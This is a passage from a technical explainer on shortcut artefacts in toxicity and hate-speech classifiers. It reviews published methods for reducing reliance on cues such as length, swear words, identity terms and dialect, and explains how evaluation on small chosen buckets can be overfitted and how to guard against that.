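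Some repairs discard the training texts that are easiest to classify, on the theory that these are most likely to contain artefacts. AFLite trains many simple classifiers on different parts of the data, discards the held-out texts that most of them get right, and repeats until the dataset reaches a chosen size. DataMaps records a model's confidence in each text's correct label during training. Texts with steadily high confidence are "easy", those with steadily low confidence are "hard", and those whose confidence fluctuates are "ambiguous". Zhou and colleagues kept a third of the tweets each time, and used a random third as a control.

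| Training data | Correlation between swear words and toxic label | Accuracy | False positive rate, identity terms | False positive rate, swear words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All tweets | 0.67 | 94.2% | 10.2% | 64.7% |
| Random third | 0.67 | 94.1% | 9.3% | 67.2% |
| AFLite | 0.60 | 93.9% | 11.3% | 68.0% |
| Ambiguous third | 0.58 | 94.3% | 7.4% | 64.4% |
| Hard third | 0.58 | 94.5% | 6.3% | 62.0% |
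| Easy third | 0.77 | 94.0% | 5.9% | 60.3% |

Training on data with a weaker artefact did not reliably make the classifier rely on it less. Swear words predicted toxicity best in the easy third of the tweets, yet the model trained on that third had the lowest false positive rates. It also had the lowest F1 on tweets with identity terms (86.8%, compared with 89.8% for ordinary training), so it probably missed more of the toxic ones. Every model flagged as toxic at least 60% of the harmless tweets that contained swear words.

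Keeping ambiguous texts did not have the same benefit on other data. Ramponi and Tonelli trained BERT on the most ambiguous third of the data from each of their four platforms and tested each model on all four. When the training and test platforms differed, the average false positive rate on harmless texts with identity terms rose from 23.6% to 26.0%. Even within their Twitter data, which also came from Founta, the rate rose from 11.0% to 14.7%. They had removed duplicates and counted only hate speech as positive, which may explain why their result differs from Zhou and colleagues'.

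### A bias-only model that absorbs the artefact

Zhou and colleagues also tried training two models together. A bias-only model receives nothing but the suspected cue, such as the number of swear words, while the main model reads the whole tweet. Training scores their combined prediction,

p̂ = softmax(log p + g(x) × log b)

where p holds the main model's probabilities for the two labels, b holds the bias-only model's, and softmax rescales the result so that the probabilities add up to 1. The learned number g(x) determines how much the bias-only prediction counts for text x. An extra term in the loss discourages the combination from ignoring the bias-only model.

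When g is 1, the formula multiplies the two models' odds. In the invented dataset of 10,000 comments, a bias-only model using only length would give odds of 0.212 for short comments and 0.053 for long ones. The combined prediction would already reflect length, so the main model would gain little by learning it. After training, the developer discards the bias-only model and uses the main model alone.

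With swear words as the cue, this method reduced the false positive rate on harmless tweets containing them from 64.7% to 43.7%, far more than any filter did. But overall accuracy fell from 94.2% to 89.7%, and the false positive rate for identity terms rose from 10.2% to 14.0%. F1 on tweets with swear words fell from 97.3% to 87.9%, which means the model missed more of the toxic ones. Accuracy returned to about 94.2% when Zhou and colleagues kept the bias-only model for testing, so the loss came from withholding useful evidence rather than from a failure of training.

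The results for slurs are too uncertain to interpret. A version of the method that covered all the listed words lowered the false positive rate on tweets with slurs from 85.7% to 71.4%. Judging by the spacing of the published rates, however, probably only about 14 of these test tweets were harmless, so the improvement would amount to two tweets. On the Davidson dataset, where nearly every tweet contains a keyword, the method appeared to make bias worse for swear words and identity terms, but each change could come from a single tweet.

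Zhou and colleagues also tested their models on 3,000 hand-written sentences, including 300 toxic ones with almost no swear words. Models trained alongside a bias-only model did better on this set than ordinary models, but models trained on filtered data did not. The gain therefore held to some extent on text from another source, although every model was poor at recognising abuse without swearing.

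### Correcting the labels

Annotators can introduce an artefact if they misread a dialect. Toxicity classifiers tend to give higher scores to text in African American English. Zhou and colleagues estimated the dialect of each tweet with an existing model, then applied the same filters and a bias-only model whose only input was the dialect estimates.

They also changed some of the labels. They assumed that a tweet in African American English should have the same label as its translation into the English more typical of white Americans. They gave GPT-3, a language model, four example translations and had it translate the training tweets. If a tweet was labelled toxic but a classifier judged its translation harmless, they relabelled the original as harmless. This changed the labels of 954 of the 8,260 tweets in African American English that had been labelled toxic, about 1% of the whole dataset.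 The team checked 50 of the changes by hand and agreed with 84% of them.

| Training | F1 | False positive rate, African American English | White authors' tweets flagged | African American authors' tweets flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.3% | 16.8% | 7.2% | 12.6% |
| With dialect-only model | 92.3% | 16.1% | 7.5% | 12.6% |
| Random third | 92.2% | 16.7% | 8.3% | 13.2% |
| AFLite | 91.9% | 16.8% | 7.3% | 11.6% |
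| Ambiguous third | 92.5% | 16.0% | 6.8% | 12.2% |
| Hard third | 92.6% | 13.7% | 6.4% | 11.7% |
| Easy third | 91.9% | 19.5% | 8.5% | 16.3% |
| Corrected labels | 91.6% | 12.7% | 6.9% | 10.6% |

The last two columns come from a separate sample of 12,000 tweets by people who had reported their race in a survey. Correcting the labels narrowed the gap between the two groups of authors from 5.4 to 3.7 percentage points. The hard third left a gap of 5.3 points, although it had nearly matched the corrected labels on the Founta tweets. Zhou and colleagues conclude that correcting biased labels works better than trying to remove the bias from a model trained on them.

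Their results support that conclusion for dialect, with some reservations. They changed labels only from toxic to harmless, so the classifier was bound to flag fewer tweets in African American English, and they don't report how many toxic ones it then missed. The sample with known authors has no toxicity labels, so the comparison assumes that both groups write toxic tweets equally often. GPT-3 also replaced swear words in some translations, so some labels may have changed because of the swearing rather than the dialect. The small drop in F1, however, may not be a real loss, because the test labels contain the same bias. Zhou and colleagues call the experiment a proof of concept and warn against using the method in practice.

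Better labels would help with a length artefact only where annotators make different mistakes on short and long texts. They would not remove an artefact that comes from collecting toxic and harmless texts in different places.

### Deleting and masking words

Ramponi and Tonelli used their list of misleading tokens to edit the training texts but not the test texts, and treated the tokens related to identity separately from the others. They either deleted the tokens or masked them, replacing each with the same special symbol. The table shows averages over all pairs of training and test platforms. The false positive rate is calculated only on harmless texts that contain an identity token.

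| Change to the training texts | F1, same platform | False positive rate, same platform | F1, other platforms | False positive rate, other platforms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.6% | 17.4% | 64.0% | 23.6% |
| Delete other tokens | 72.7% | 18.0% | 63.9% | 25.6% |
| Mask other tokens | 72.8% | 16.5% | 63.9% | 23.2% |
| Delete identity tokens | 72.0% | 13.3% | 62.6% | 17.2% |
| Mask identity tokens | 72.3% | 9.1% | 62.0% | 11.8% |

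Masking identity tokens halved the false positive rate, including on platforms the model had not trained on, and lowered F1 by one or two points. The trade-off was largest for the model trained on Twitter and tested on Stormfront, whose false positive rate fell from 40.2% to 11.6% while F1 fell from 67.7% to 63.1%. Ramponi and Tonelli suggest that masking works better than deletion because the model attaches the artefact's predictive value to the mask, which never appears in testing, whereas after deletion it can attach that value to neighbouring words.

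Ramponi and Tonelli had used training texts from all four platforms to compile the list, so the other platforms were not entirely new. They also do not report recall for hateful texts that contain identity tokens. Hate speech often names its target, so the drop in F1 could mean that the model had become less likely to flag texts that mention a group, whether or not they are hateful.

Deleting or masking the tokens unrelated to identity barely changed F1 on new platforms. This is weak evidence about collection artefacts, because the list of these tokens leaves out ones such as "rt" that predict hate on one platform and so are more likely to mislead a classifier on other platforms.

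### Teaching a classifier to find misleading words

Ramponi and Tonelli's annotators had to judge 200 tokens by hand. In *Identifying Spurious Correlations for Robust Text Classification*, Wang and Culotta tried to automate most of that work. They trained a simple classifier to find the words that best predicted each label, then looked for sentences that used a different word in a similar context. If swapping the word tends to change the label, the word is probably genuine evidence. They estimate its effect as

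τ = (1/N) × Σ (y of the sentence − y of its closest match)

where N is the number of sentences containing the word and y is 1 for a toxic sentence and −1 for a harmless one. Suppose a word occurs in four toxic sentences. If three of their closest matches are harmless and one is toxic, τ is (2 + 2 + 2 + 0)/4, or 1.5. If all four matches are toxic, τ is zero and the word looks spurious.

A close match isn't always available, so Wang and Culotta combined τ with other measures, such as how similar the matched contexts were. They had people label 113 words from online comments and 117 from tweets as spurious or genuine, then trained a second classifier to predict those judgements. Its AUC was 0.82 for the comments and 0.69 for the tweets. When they trained it on words from one dataset and tested it on the other, the AUCs were 0.73 and 0.74. It classified "idiot" and "moron" as genuine and "brothers"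 and "narrative" as spurious, but wrongly classified "parasites" as spurious.

Removing the suspected spurious words from the toxicity classifier's vocabulary raised accuracy by up to 20 percentage points for comments and 30 for tweets, but only on harmless sentences containing spurious words. Every sentence in that test group is harmless, so a classifier that flagged nothing would score 100% on it. In a parallel experiment with film and book reviews, AUC fell by about 20 points on texts where the spurious words had pointed to the right label, and overall performance gradually declined.

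Knowledge of which words are misleading therefore transferred fairly well between datasets. Wang and Culotta did not test whether the repaired toxicity classifiers worked on another dataset. They studied only words, though they also limited sentence length, which would have reduced any length artefact.

### Training for the worst group

Group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO, keeps all the data and changes the goal of training. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, divide the training examples into groups by label and suspected artefact, then choose the model f that minimises the loss of the worst group:

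minimise over f: max over g of (1/n_g) × Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

The sum covers the n_g examples in group g, and ℓ is the same loss as in ordinary training. The developer has to know each example's group during training but not when using the model.

In the invented dataset, the groups would be short toxic, short harmless, long toxic and long harmless comments. A model that uses only length gives long comments a 5% chance of being toxic, so its loss on the 300 long toxic ones is 3.00. Giving every comment a 10% chance lowers the worst group's loss to 2.30, and giving every comment 50% lowers it to 0.69. No model can do better without using the words, so training no longer favours using length alone. However, the scores no longer match the 10% base rate of toxic comments, so a platform would have to choose a new flagging threshold.

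Group DRO fails if the model can memorise its training data, because the training loss is then close to zero in every group and there is no worse group to prioritise. Sagawa and colleagues showed this on pairs of sentences in which words such as "never" predicted contradiction. With ordinary training settings, group DRO raised worst-group accuracy only from 65.7% to 66.4%. With early stopping, it reached 77.7%, compared with 66.0% for an ordinary model also stopped early. Average accuracy was 81.4% with group DRO and 82.8% without it.

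Small groups are also the easiest to memorise. Sagawa and colleagues therefore propose adding C/√n_g to each group's loss, where C is a constant that the developer chooses. This term would be 4.4 times as large for the long toxic comments as for the 5,700 long harmless ones. It gives a small group more weight in training, including any wrong labels in that group. If a third of the long toxic comments were really harmless, group DRO could train the classifier largely to reproduce the annotators' mistakes.

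### Worst-group results on CivilComments

The standard toxicity test for such methods is CivilComments-WILDS, one of the benchmarks described in *WILDS* (2020). It contains 450,000 comments, and its main score is worst-group accuracy over the 16 combinations of label and identity. Dividing by label matters because a classifier could have the same overall accuracy on comments about two identities while wrongly flagging harmless comments about one of them far more often.

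*Gradient Matching for Domain Generalization* (2021), an early comparison on this benchmark, found that ordinary training had the highest average accuracy but the lowest worst-group accuracy. The paper's own method, Fish, favours training steps that suit several groups at once. It beat the best existing method by 4 percentage points on the worst group.

Ravuru and Srivastava have since compared a wider range of correction methods. They had a language model propose patterns in the comments, kept ten that predicted the label, and used them to define groups without identity labels from human annotators. The table shows worst-group accuracy, averaged over three runs.

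| Method | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 59.0% | 55.7% |
| Erasing the directions that encode the patterns | 65.4% | 64.6% |
| Bias-only model | 66.0% | 64.9% |
| Retraining the whole model on balanced groups | 67.0% | 71.8% |
| Retraining only the classification head on balanced groups | 71.8% | 72.1% |

The best method trains a model as usual, freezes everything except the classification head, then retrains the head on equal numbers of texts from each group. For BERT, it lowered average accuracy by 1.6 points, to 91.0%. Ravuru and Srivastava cite 70.1% for an earlier version that used human identity labels. Even with the best method, the classifiers misclassified more than a quarter of the comments in the worst group.

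Scores on this dataset are comparable only if they are calculated for the same groups. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) uses four groups in one experiment, dividing comments only by label and by whether they mention any identity. Merging identities can hide the worst failures. For one model in *Fisher-Glass Learning* (2026), accuracy was 60.1% on harmless comments that mention Muslims and 44.0% on those that mention Black people.

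Improving accuracy on the worst group can also reduce it on others. Ravuru and Srivastava trained BERT with two versions of a bias-only model, one based on their ten patterns and the other on single words that predicted toxicity. For each of the eight identities, the version with the ten patterns was more accurate on harmless comments and less accurate on toxic ones. They attributed this to a weaker link between identity and toxicity, which led the classifier to flag fewer harmless comments but miss more abuse aimed at the same groups.

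One of their ten patterns, insults such as "idiot" and "stupid", is also hard to call spurious. Editing the patterns out of comments that contained such insults lowered BERT's toxicity score by 67 percentage points, the largest effect of the ten, but a comment may really be less toxic without its insult. When the same procedure found no misleading features in film reviews, Ravuru and Srivastava explained that a sentiment classifier is supposed to measure words of praise and criticism. The same reasoning applies to insults in a toxicity classifier.

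The test comments in CivilComments-WILDS come from the same collection as the training comments, so these gains do not show that the methods would work on another platform. The ranking of methods also depends on the task. On sentence pairs, a weighted version of the bias-only method raised BERT's accuracy on the HANS test by 12.6 points, while retraining the head did not help.

### Adapting the repairs to length

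The methods of Zhou, Ramponi, Wang and their colleagues target words or dialect, and none of Ravuru and Srivastava's ten toxicity patterns concerns length. Several of the methods could be adapted to length. A bias-only model could take the number of words as its only input, and group DRO could use length groups, which a program can assign without annotators by counting words. Masking would not work, since every text has a length.

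The simplest option is to weight the training comments so that both length buckets have the same base rate. In the invented dataset, this requires weights of 0.57 for short toxic comments, 1.09 for short harmless ones, 2.00 for long toxic ones and 0.95 for long harmless ones. Both buckets then have an effective base rate of 10%, and the developer can keep every comment. But weighting does not add any variety to the 300 long toxic comments, and each wrong label among them counts double. Balancing also doesn't guarantee better results on new data, as Fomin found when he balanced the labels within each of his datasets of malicious prompts.

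Some evidence from another task suggests that classifiers learn to use length even when nobody has filtered the data in a way that creates a length artefact. Ravuru and Srivastava found that MNLI sentence pairs had 3.3 times the odds of being labelled "neutral" when the second sentence was more than 1.5 times as long as the first. When they edited such pairs to remove the pattern, the predicted probability of "neutral" fell by an average of 11 points, and it fell in every run of both BERT and RoBERTa. The edits may also have removed other cues, so 11 points is an upper estimate of the effect of length. Ravuru and Srivastava also balanced the data on this pattern and others together, and the models improved on HANS. This improvement does not show whether the models relied less on length, because the balancing covered several patterns and HANS tests for reliance on shared words.

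The same search found length and formatting features in RewardBench2, a set of preferred and rejected answers for testing reward models. In one of its six parts, nine of the ten strongest predictors concerned structure, such as length or formatting, rather than particular words. Headings were among the predictors in another part, which tests factual accuracy. Ravuru and Srivastava did not test whether any reward model relied on these features. A developer who trains a guard model on paired answers could run the same search before training, since a program can check a length threshold or count list items as easily as it can look for a word.

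## How evaluation by chosen buckets can itself be overfitted

A developer who repairs a length artefact hopes to shrink the performance gap between short and long comments, but the gap can shrink even if the classifier is no better. A gap can also appear by chance where there is no real difference. Small buckets give noisy scores. Developers may also choose cut points after seeing the results, pick whichever model scores best on the buckets, or train the classifier on the very features that the buckets test.

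### Chance gaps in small buckets

In the invented dataset of 10,000 comments, the classifier caught 150 of the 300 long toxic ones, a recall of 50%. Another 300 comments from the same source would probably give a slightly different figure. For a share p measured on n texts, the usual 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

which here is 5.7 percentage points either way. A test set one twentieth the size would have 500 comments, only 15 of them long and toxic, and the margin would be about 25 points. A measured recall of 50% would then fit a true recall of anything from about 25% to 75%.

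Testing more buckets produces more false alarms. Suppose a developer tests twenty buckets for unusual results, each at the 5% level, and the classifier is equally good in all of them. If the buckets are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. If buckets share comments, they are not independent, and the chance is usually lower but still well above 5%.

Reducing the margin to 5 points takes about 384 toxic comments per bucket. At the 5% base rate of the long comments in the example, a developer would have to label about 7,700 long comments to find that many. At the 0.29% rate that Tonneau and colleagues estimated for hateful tweets, filling a single bucket covering all lengths would take about 132,000 random tweets. Searching for likely abuse would mean less labelling, but it could bring the artefacts of keyword search into the test.

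### Cut points chosen after seeing the results

Suppose the developer sorts the 300 long toxic comments into ten bands of 30 by length, and the true recall is 50% in every band. On average, the best band will score about 28 points higher than the worst by chance alone. Anyone who then chose those two bands as buckets could report a large gap that a fresh sample would not reproduce.

The choice of cut point can also hide a real gap. If the developer moves the boundary so that 200 of the 700 short toxic comments count as long, and the classifier catches 90% of those 200, recall in the long bucket rises from 50% (150 of 300) to 66% (330 of 500) without any change to the classifier.

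A developer can make either mistake in good faith. For example, they may try a cutoff of 100 characters, see nothing of interest, try 150, and then forget to mention the first attempt.

### Choosing a model by its bucket scores

Developers usually train many versions of a classifier and keep the one that scores best. Suppose 20 versions all have a true recall of 50% on long toxic comments. Their measured recalls on the 300-comment bucket vary with a standard deviation of 2.9 points. The highest of 20 independent results is on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so the chosen version's measured recall overstates its true recall by about 5 points. If the bucket held 15 comments, the overstatement would be about 24 points.

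This assumes that the versions make independent errors. Versions trained on the same data tend to miss the same comments. If the errors in their measured recalls had a correlation of 0.75, the overstatement would be half as large. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) offers this similarity as a reason why reusing a test set does less harm than theory suggests.

The harm can be greater if each new model depends on earlier scores. *Rip van Winkle's Razor* (2021) contrasts an experimenter who designs every model before scoring any of them with one who sees each score before designing the next model. As an extreme example, suppose a bucket has 300 comments, half of them toxic, and a developer scores 100 sets of random guesses on it. The best single set will be about 57% accurate. But if the developer reverses every set that scored below 50%, then takes a majority vote of all 100,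 the result will be about 68% accurate on this bucket and 50% accurate on any other comments. According to *The Benchmark Lottery* (2021), the accuracy gained this way grows, in the worst case, in proportion to √(i/N), where i is the number of earlier scores seen and N is the size of the test set.

Selection can distort a comparison even without chance errors. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compared nine training methods on image datasets that each contain several kinds of images, called domains. It held out one domain at a time for testing and tried 20 random settings for each method. One dataset was Colored MNIST, in which the relationship between a digit's colour and its label varies between domains. The table shows the accuracy of ordinary training and invariant risk minimisation (IRM) on this dataset under three ways of choosing the settings.

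| Images used to choose the settings | Ordinary training | IRM |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out images from the training domains | 52.0% | 51.8% |
| Each training domain in turn, left out of training | 34.2% | 36.3% |
| Images from the test domain | 58.5% | 70.2% |

IRM shows no useful advantage over ordinary training in the top row but beats it by nearly 12 points in the bottom row. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz used separate images for choosing the settings and for the final score, so the advantage in the bottom row comes from knowing what the test domain is like rather than from fitting quirks of particular test images. Averaged over all seven datasets, no method beat ordinary training by more than a point under any of the three rules.

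The same applies to a developer who chooses settings by their recall on long toxic comments. The choice may well improve the classifier on long comments, but the result no longer shows how the training method would handle an artefact that nobody had measured. Adragna and colleagues had the advantage of such a measurement, because they chose their IRM settings partly by accuracy on the reversed test data. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz recommend that a method come with its own rule for choosing settings, and that researchers disclose any use of the test domain and limit access to it. In their own experiments, they allowed each method 20 scores on the test domain.

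### Separate thresholds make length part of the rule

A developer can close the gap in recall without retraining the classifier, by flagging long comments at a lower score than short ones. In the invented example, this could raise recall on long comments from 50% to 90%, the same as on short ones. If the scores follow bell curves as before, the false positive rate on long comments would rise from 1% to about 15%. The platform would then catch 120 more toxic comments and flag about 790 more harmless ones.

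The bucket check would show equal recall, but the classifier's scores would be unchanged. Length used to affect decisions only through the scores, and now it is also part of the decision rule. A short comment that scores between the two thresholds stays up. If its author adds a harmless sentence that takes it over the length boundary and its score stays the same, the platform flags it.

Separate thresholds can be reasonable if a classifier scores all long comments too low, because a lower threshold for those comments corrects some of the error. But the correction depends on the relationship between length and scores staying the same, and the developer has to estimate the correction from the toxic comments in the bucket. With only 15 toxic comments, the threshold for 90% recall would depend on the lowest two or so scores.

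### Training on the tests

Nejadgholi and colleagues used 280 test sentences from *HateCheck* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020), a test set designed to expose weaknesses that an overall score can hide. It has 3,728 short texts in 29 groups, called functionalities, each testing one ability. For example, one functionality contains hate phrased as a question, and another contains harmless words spelled like slurs. The functionalities belong to 11 broader classes, such as negation and slurs. Many of the texts come from templates that name one of seven groups of people, including women, Muslims and immigrants.

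Each functionality in HateCheck is in effect a bucket of texts chosen for what they test, so researchers can use it to see what happens when developers train for the buckets. In *Checking HateCheck*, Luz de Araujo and Roth (2022) trained BERT on the Davidson or Founta tweets and then on part of HateCheck. They left out one functionality, one group of people or one whole class at a time, and tested the model on the cases left out.

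Accuracy rose on functionalities and groups of people left out of the extra training, and all of these gains were statistically significant. On whole classes left out of it, accuracy fell slightly, by amounts that chance could explain (p = 0.72 for the model first trained on Davidson and 0.17 for Founta). This fits the way HateCheck is built. If "[group] lives do not matter" is left out, the training data may still include "No [group] deserves to die", another negated statement from the same class. A new group of people appears in the same templates as the others. If the whole negation class is left out, the training data contains nothing so similar.

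F1 on ordinary tweets also dropped significantly in every comparison. Some of the errors show that the model had learned a new artefact. All the misspelled texts in HateCheck are hateful, including those with a space between every letter. One harmless tweet asked for a scholarship in letters spaced out like this. Before the extra training, the model gave it a 98% chance of being harmless, and afterwards 1%.

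The gains on unseen functionalities may be slightly overstated, because Luz de Araujo and Roth chose the training settings by the loss on a validation set that included some cases from the functionality they had left out. The same advantage applied when they left out whole classes, which makes the lack of any gain there more convincing. They trained on the tweets first and then on HateCheck, and did not test whether mixing the two would have preserved more of what the model learned from the tweets.

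This suggests that training a classifier on padded insults will probably improve its performance on other padded insults. It might also help with other kinds of padding, but there is little reason to expect it to help with an unrelated artefact such as capital letters.

### Correcting one shortcut and exposing another

Correcting one shortcut can make a classifier do worse on another. *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2022) tested this with UrbanCars, a set of pictures in which the task is to tell city cars from country cars. Each car appears against a city or country background with another object beside it, such as a fire hydrant or a cow. In the training data, the background and the object each match the type of car 95% of the time. Li and colleagues measured how much accuracy fell when the background, the object or both were misleading. Several methods designed to correct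 shortcuts reduced the model's reliance on one cue but increased its reliance on the other.

Li and colleagues also found a shortcut in ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in which many training pictures of cartons carry a Chinese watermark. When they added a similar watermark to all the test pictures, the accuracy of ResNet-50, a common image classifier, fell from 76.1% to 49.4%. A version trained on restyled pictures to make it rely less on texture appeared to rely more on the watermark to recognise cartons. The watermark raised its accuracy on cartons by 52 points, compared with 40 for the ordinary version.

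This comparison is weaker than it looks. ImageNet has 50 test pictures per category, so the 12-point difference is only six pictures. Over all categories, the watermark reduced the restyled version's accuracy by less (17.3 points, against 26.7). The UrbanCars test set is also small. The supplement to *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (2023) gives its size as 500 pictures, of which about 125 have only a misleading background and about 125 only a misleading object. At 80% accuracy, the margin of error on 125 pictures is about 7 points.

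Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, uses a simplified model that adds up evidence to explain how the effect can arise. Suppose a toxicity classifier flags a comment if its total is above zero. An insult adds 1, brevity adds 1.5 and length subtracts 1.5. Exclamation marks add 1, and their absence subtracts 1. A long insult with exclamation marks has a total of 1 − 1.5 + 1 = 0.5, so the classifier flags it. If the developer then trains the classifier to ignore exclamation marks, the total falls to −0.5 and the classifier misses the comment. Its reliance on length has not changed, but exclamation marks no longer offset it. A wider gap between short and long comments after a repair therefore doesn't prove that the classifier now relies more on length.

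In Alavi's simplified model, correcting more shortcuts never lowers worst-group accuracy, although it can lower accuracy on other groups. In the example, the worst group is long insults without exclamation marks. Their total rises from −1.5 to −0.5, but the classifier still misses them.

The size of the effect varied greatly in Alavi's experiments. One used pictures of cats and dogs with eight planted cues, each a stronger cue than the animal itself. Training a network to ignore four of them lowered its accuracy by 42.4 points on pictures where only the other four were misleading. The side effect was much smaller with photographs of birds and two planted cues, a background and a watermark. Training the network to ignore the background lowered accuracy from 97.3% to 93.5% when only the watermark was misleading, but raised worst-group accuracy from 66.5% to 93.4%, so the repair was clearly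 worthwhile there. The paper is a preprint by a single author, who used AI tools to develop the theory and draft the proofs, though simulations agreed closely with the theory.

Alavi recommends reporting results for every combination of cues, which would reveal side effects like these. But each additional yes-or-no cue doubles the number of groups. Four cues would divide the 300 long toxic comments into 16 groups averaging 19 comments, with a margin of error of more than 20 points. Even complete results would cover only the shortcuts that developers know about. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* argues more generally that a model can pass tests for known shortcuts without using meaningful features.

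### Does repeated testing do much harm in practice?

People have long worried that reusing a test set makes its scores unreliable. *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014) cited Kaggle, a website that runs machine learning competitions, as clear evidence of this. Kaggle randomly divides each test set into two parts. Competitors see their scores on the public part throughout the competition, but their scores on the private part decide the winner. If competitors overfit the public part, their private scores should be lower than their public ones.

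*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil et al., 2019) compared public and private leaderboard scores in 120 competitions, each with at least 1,000 submissions. The two scores matched closely in most cases. Even among the best submissions, any overfitting usually amounted to less than one percentage point of accuracy.

This is good evidence about overall scores on large test sets, but weaker evidence about small buckets. In the four accuracy competitions with the most submissions, the public part had between 3,171 and more than 500,000 examples. Chance errors shrink with the square root of the sample size, so an overstatement of half a point on 30,000 comments would become 5 points on 300, other things being equal. One of the few competitions where the scores differed substantially had only 90 public examples. Another had about 4,000 test examples in total,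 but they came from only seven people. An abuse bucket can have the same problem if a few accounts wrote most of its toxic comments.

Kaggle competitors also see only an overall score, whereas a developer who reads the misclassified comments in a bucket learns much more about that bucket and can fit it more closely. The number of labels may matter too. Toxicity classifiers usually have two, and test sets with many labels are harder to overfit, according to *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (2019).

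In *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026) trained 36,000 models to measure the effect of choosing settings on the test set. They compared models chosen by test score with models chosen on separate validation data. Choosing by test score raised the reported accuracy by 0.1 to 0.2 points on CIFAR-10, with 60,000 pictures in total, and by 1.0 to 1.6 points on MRPC, with 4,076 sentence pairs. The ranking of models hardly changed on either dataset, so Fregonara and colleagues suggest that comparisons can remain fair if developers treat every model the same way.

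That helps someone choosing between classifiers, but a platform that wants to know how much abuse it misses needs an accurate recall figure as well as a ranking. Fregonara and colleagues also chose settings at random, so no choice depended on earlier scores, and they note that methods that learn from earlier results could overfit more. The effect is not inevitable, since *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) found no overtuning, a related form of overfitting, in about 60% of the tuning runs it examined.

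### Protecting a bucket score

The easiest precaution is to write down the buckets, the measure and the flagging threshold before scoring anything. Developers can still investigate an unexpected pattern, but they should confirm it on new comments.

Every score should also come with a margin of error, and developers who test many buckets should correct for the number of tests. The simplest method, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% significance level by the number of tests. With 20 buckets, each test uses a 0.25% level, which brings the chance of any false alarm across all 20 back to about 5%. The margin of error on the 300-comment bucket then grows from 5.7 to 8.7 points.

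The correction makes real gaps harder to confirm. In the full invented dataset, the difference in recall between short and long comments (90% against 50%) is 12.9 times its standard error, above the 3.0 that the corrected test requires. In the 500-comment test set, the same difference would be about 2.9 times its standard error and would fail the test. A non-significant result in a bucket of 15 comments is therefore no evidence that the classifier treats short and long comments alike.

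Neither precaution removes the bias from choosing the best of many models. For that, developers need a sealed set of comments that they use only once, after making all their choices. If the best of 20 equally good versions scored 55% on the open bucket, it would score 50% on average on the sealed one. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) advises keeping several test sets and using each one for validation after its turn as the final test. However, splitting 300 long toxic comments equally between an open bucket and a sealed one raises the margin of error on each to 8 points.

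Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, describe a way to use a sealed set more than once. Their method, Thresholdout, puts a program between the developer and the sealed comments. To check recall on long toxic comments, it would work like this:

1. The program calculates the classifier's recall on an open set, which the developer can inspect freely, and on the sealed set.
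2. If the two figures differ by less than a threshold, such as 4 points with a small random adjustment, the program reports the open figure.
3. If they differ by more, the program reports the sealed figure with some random noise added and deducts one from a fixed budget.
4. When the budget runs out, the program stops answering.

If recall is 52% on the open set and 50% on the sealed set, the developer will probably see 52% and learn only that the two are close. If it is 70% on the open set and 50% on the sealed set, the developer will see something like 51%, a warning that the classifier has overfitted the open set. The noise limits what the answers reveal about any one sealed comment, so the developer can't gradually fit the classifier to the sealed set.

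Thresholdout works much better on large test sets than on small buckets. One comment changes recall by a third of a point in a bucket of 300, but by only a three-hundredth of a point in one of 30,000. Hiding each comment equally well therefore takes 100 times as much noise in the smaller bucket. If 0.05 points were enough for 30,000 comments, 300 would need 5 points, about as large as the error that the method is meant to prevent. The open set also shouldn't be the classifier's training data. A classifier that has memorised its training comments would have a recall near 100% on them, so almost every question would use up some of the budget. Developers also lose the protection if they read the misclassified comments in the sealed set, so they need to read those in the open set instead.

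None of these methods detects a shortcut that the buckets leave out. A separate team can look for such shortcuts by testing for features that it keeps secret from the developers, such as exclamation marks, quotation or spaced-out letters. The results for HateCheck suggest that the secret features should differ in kind from those the developers already know, because training on one negated statement can help a classifier with another. Once the team reports a failure in enough detail for the developers to fix it, that feature is no longer secret, so the team has to keep adding new ones. The team also can't test for features it hasn't thought of. Leaving whole datasets out of training, as *When Benchmarks Lie* does, can reveal shortcuts that nobody has identified in advance.
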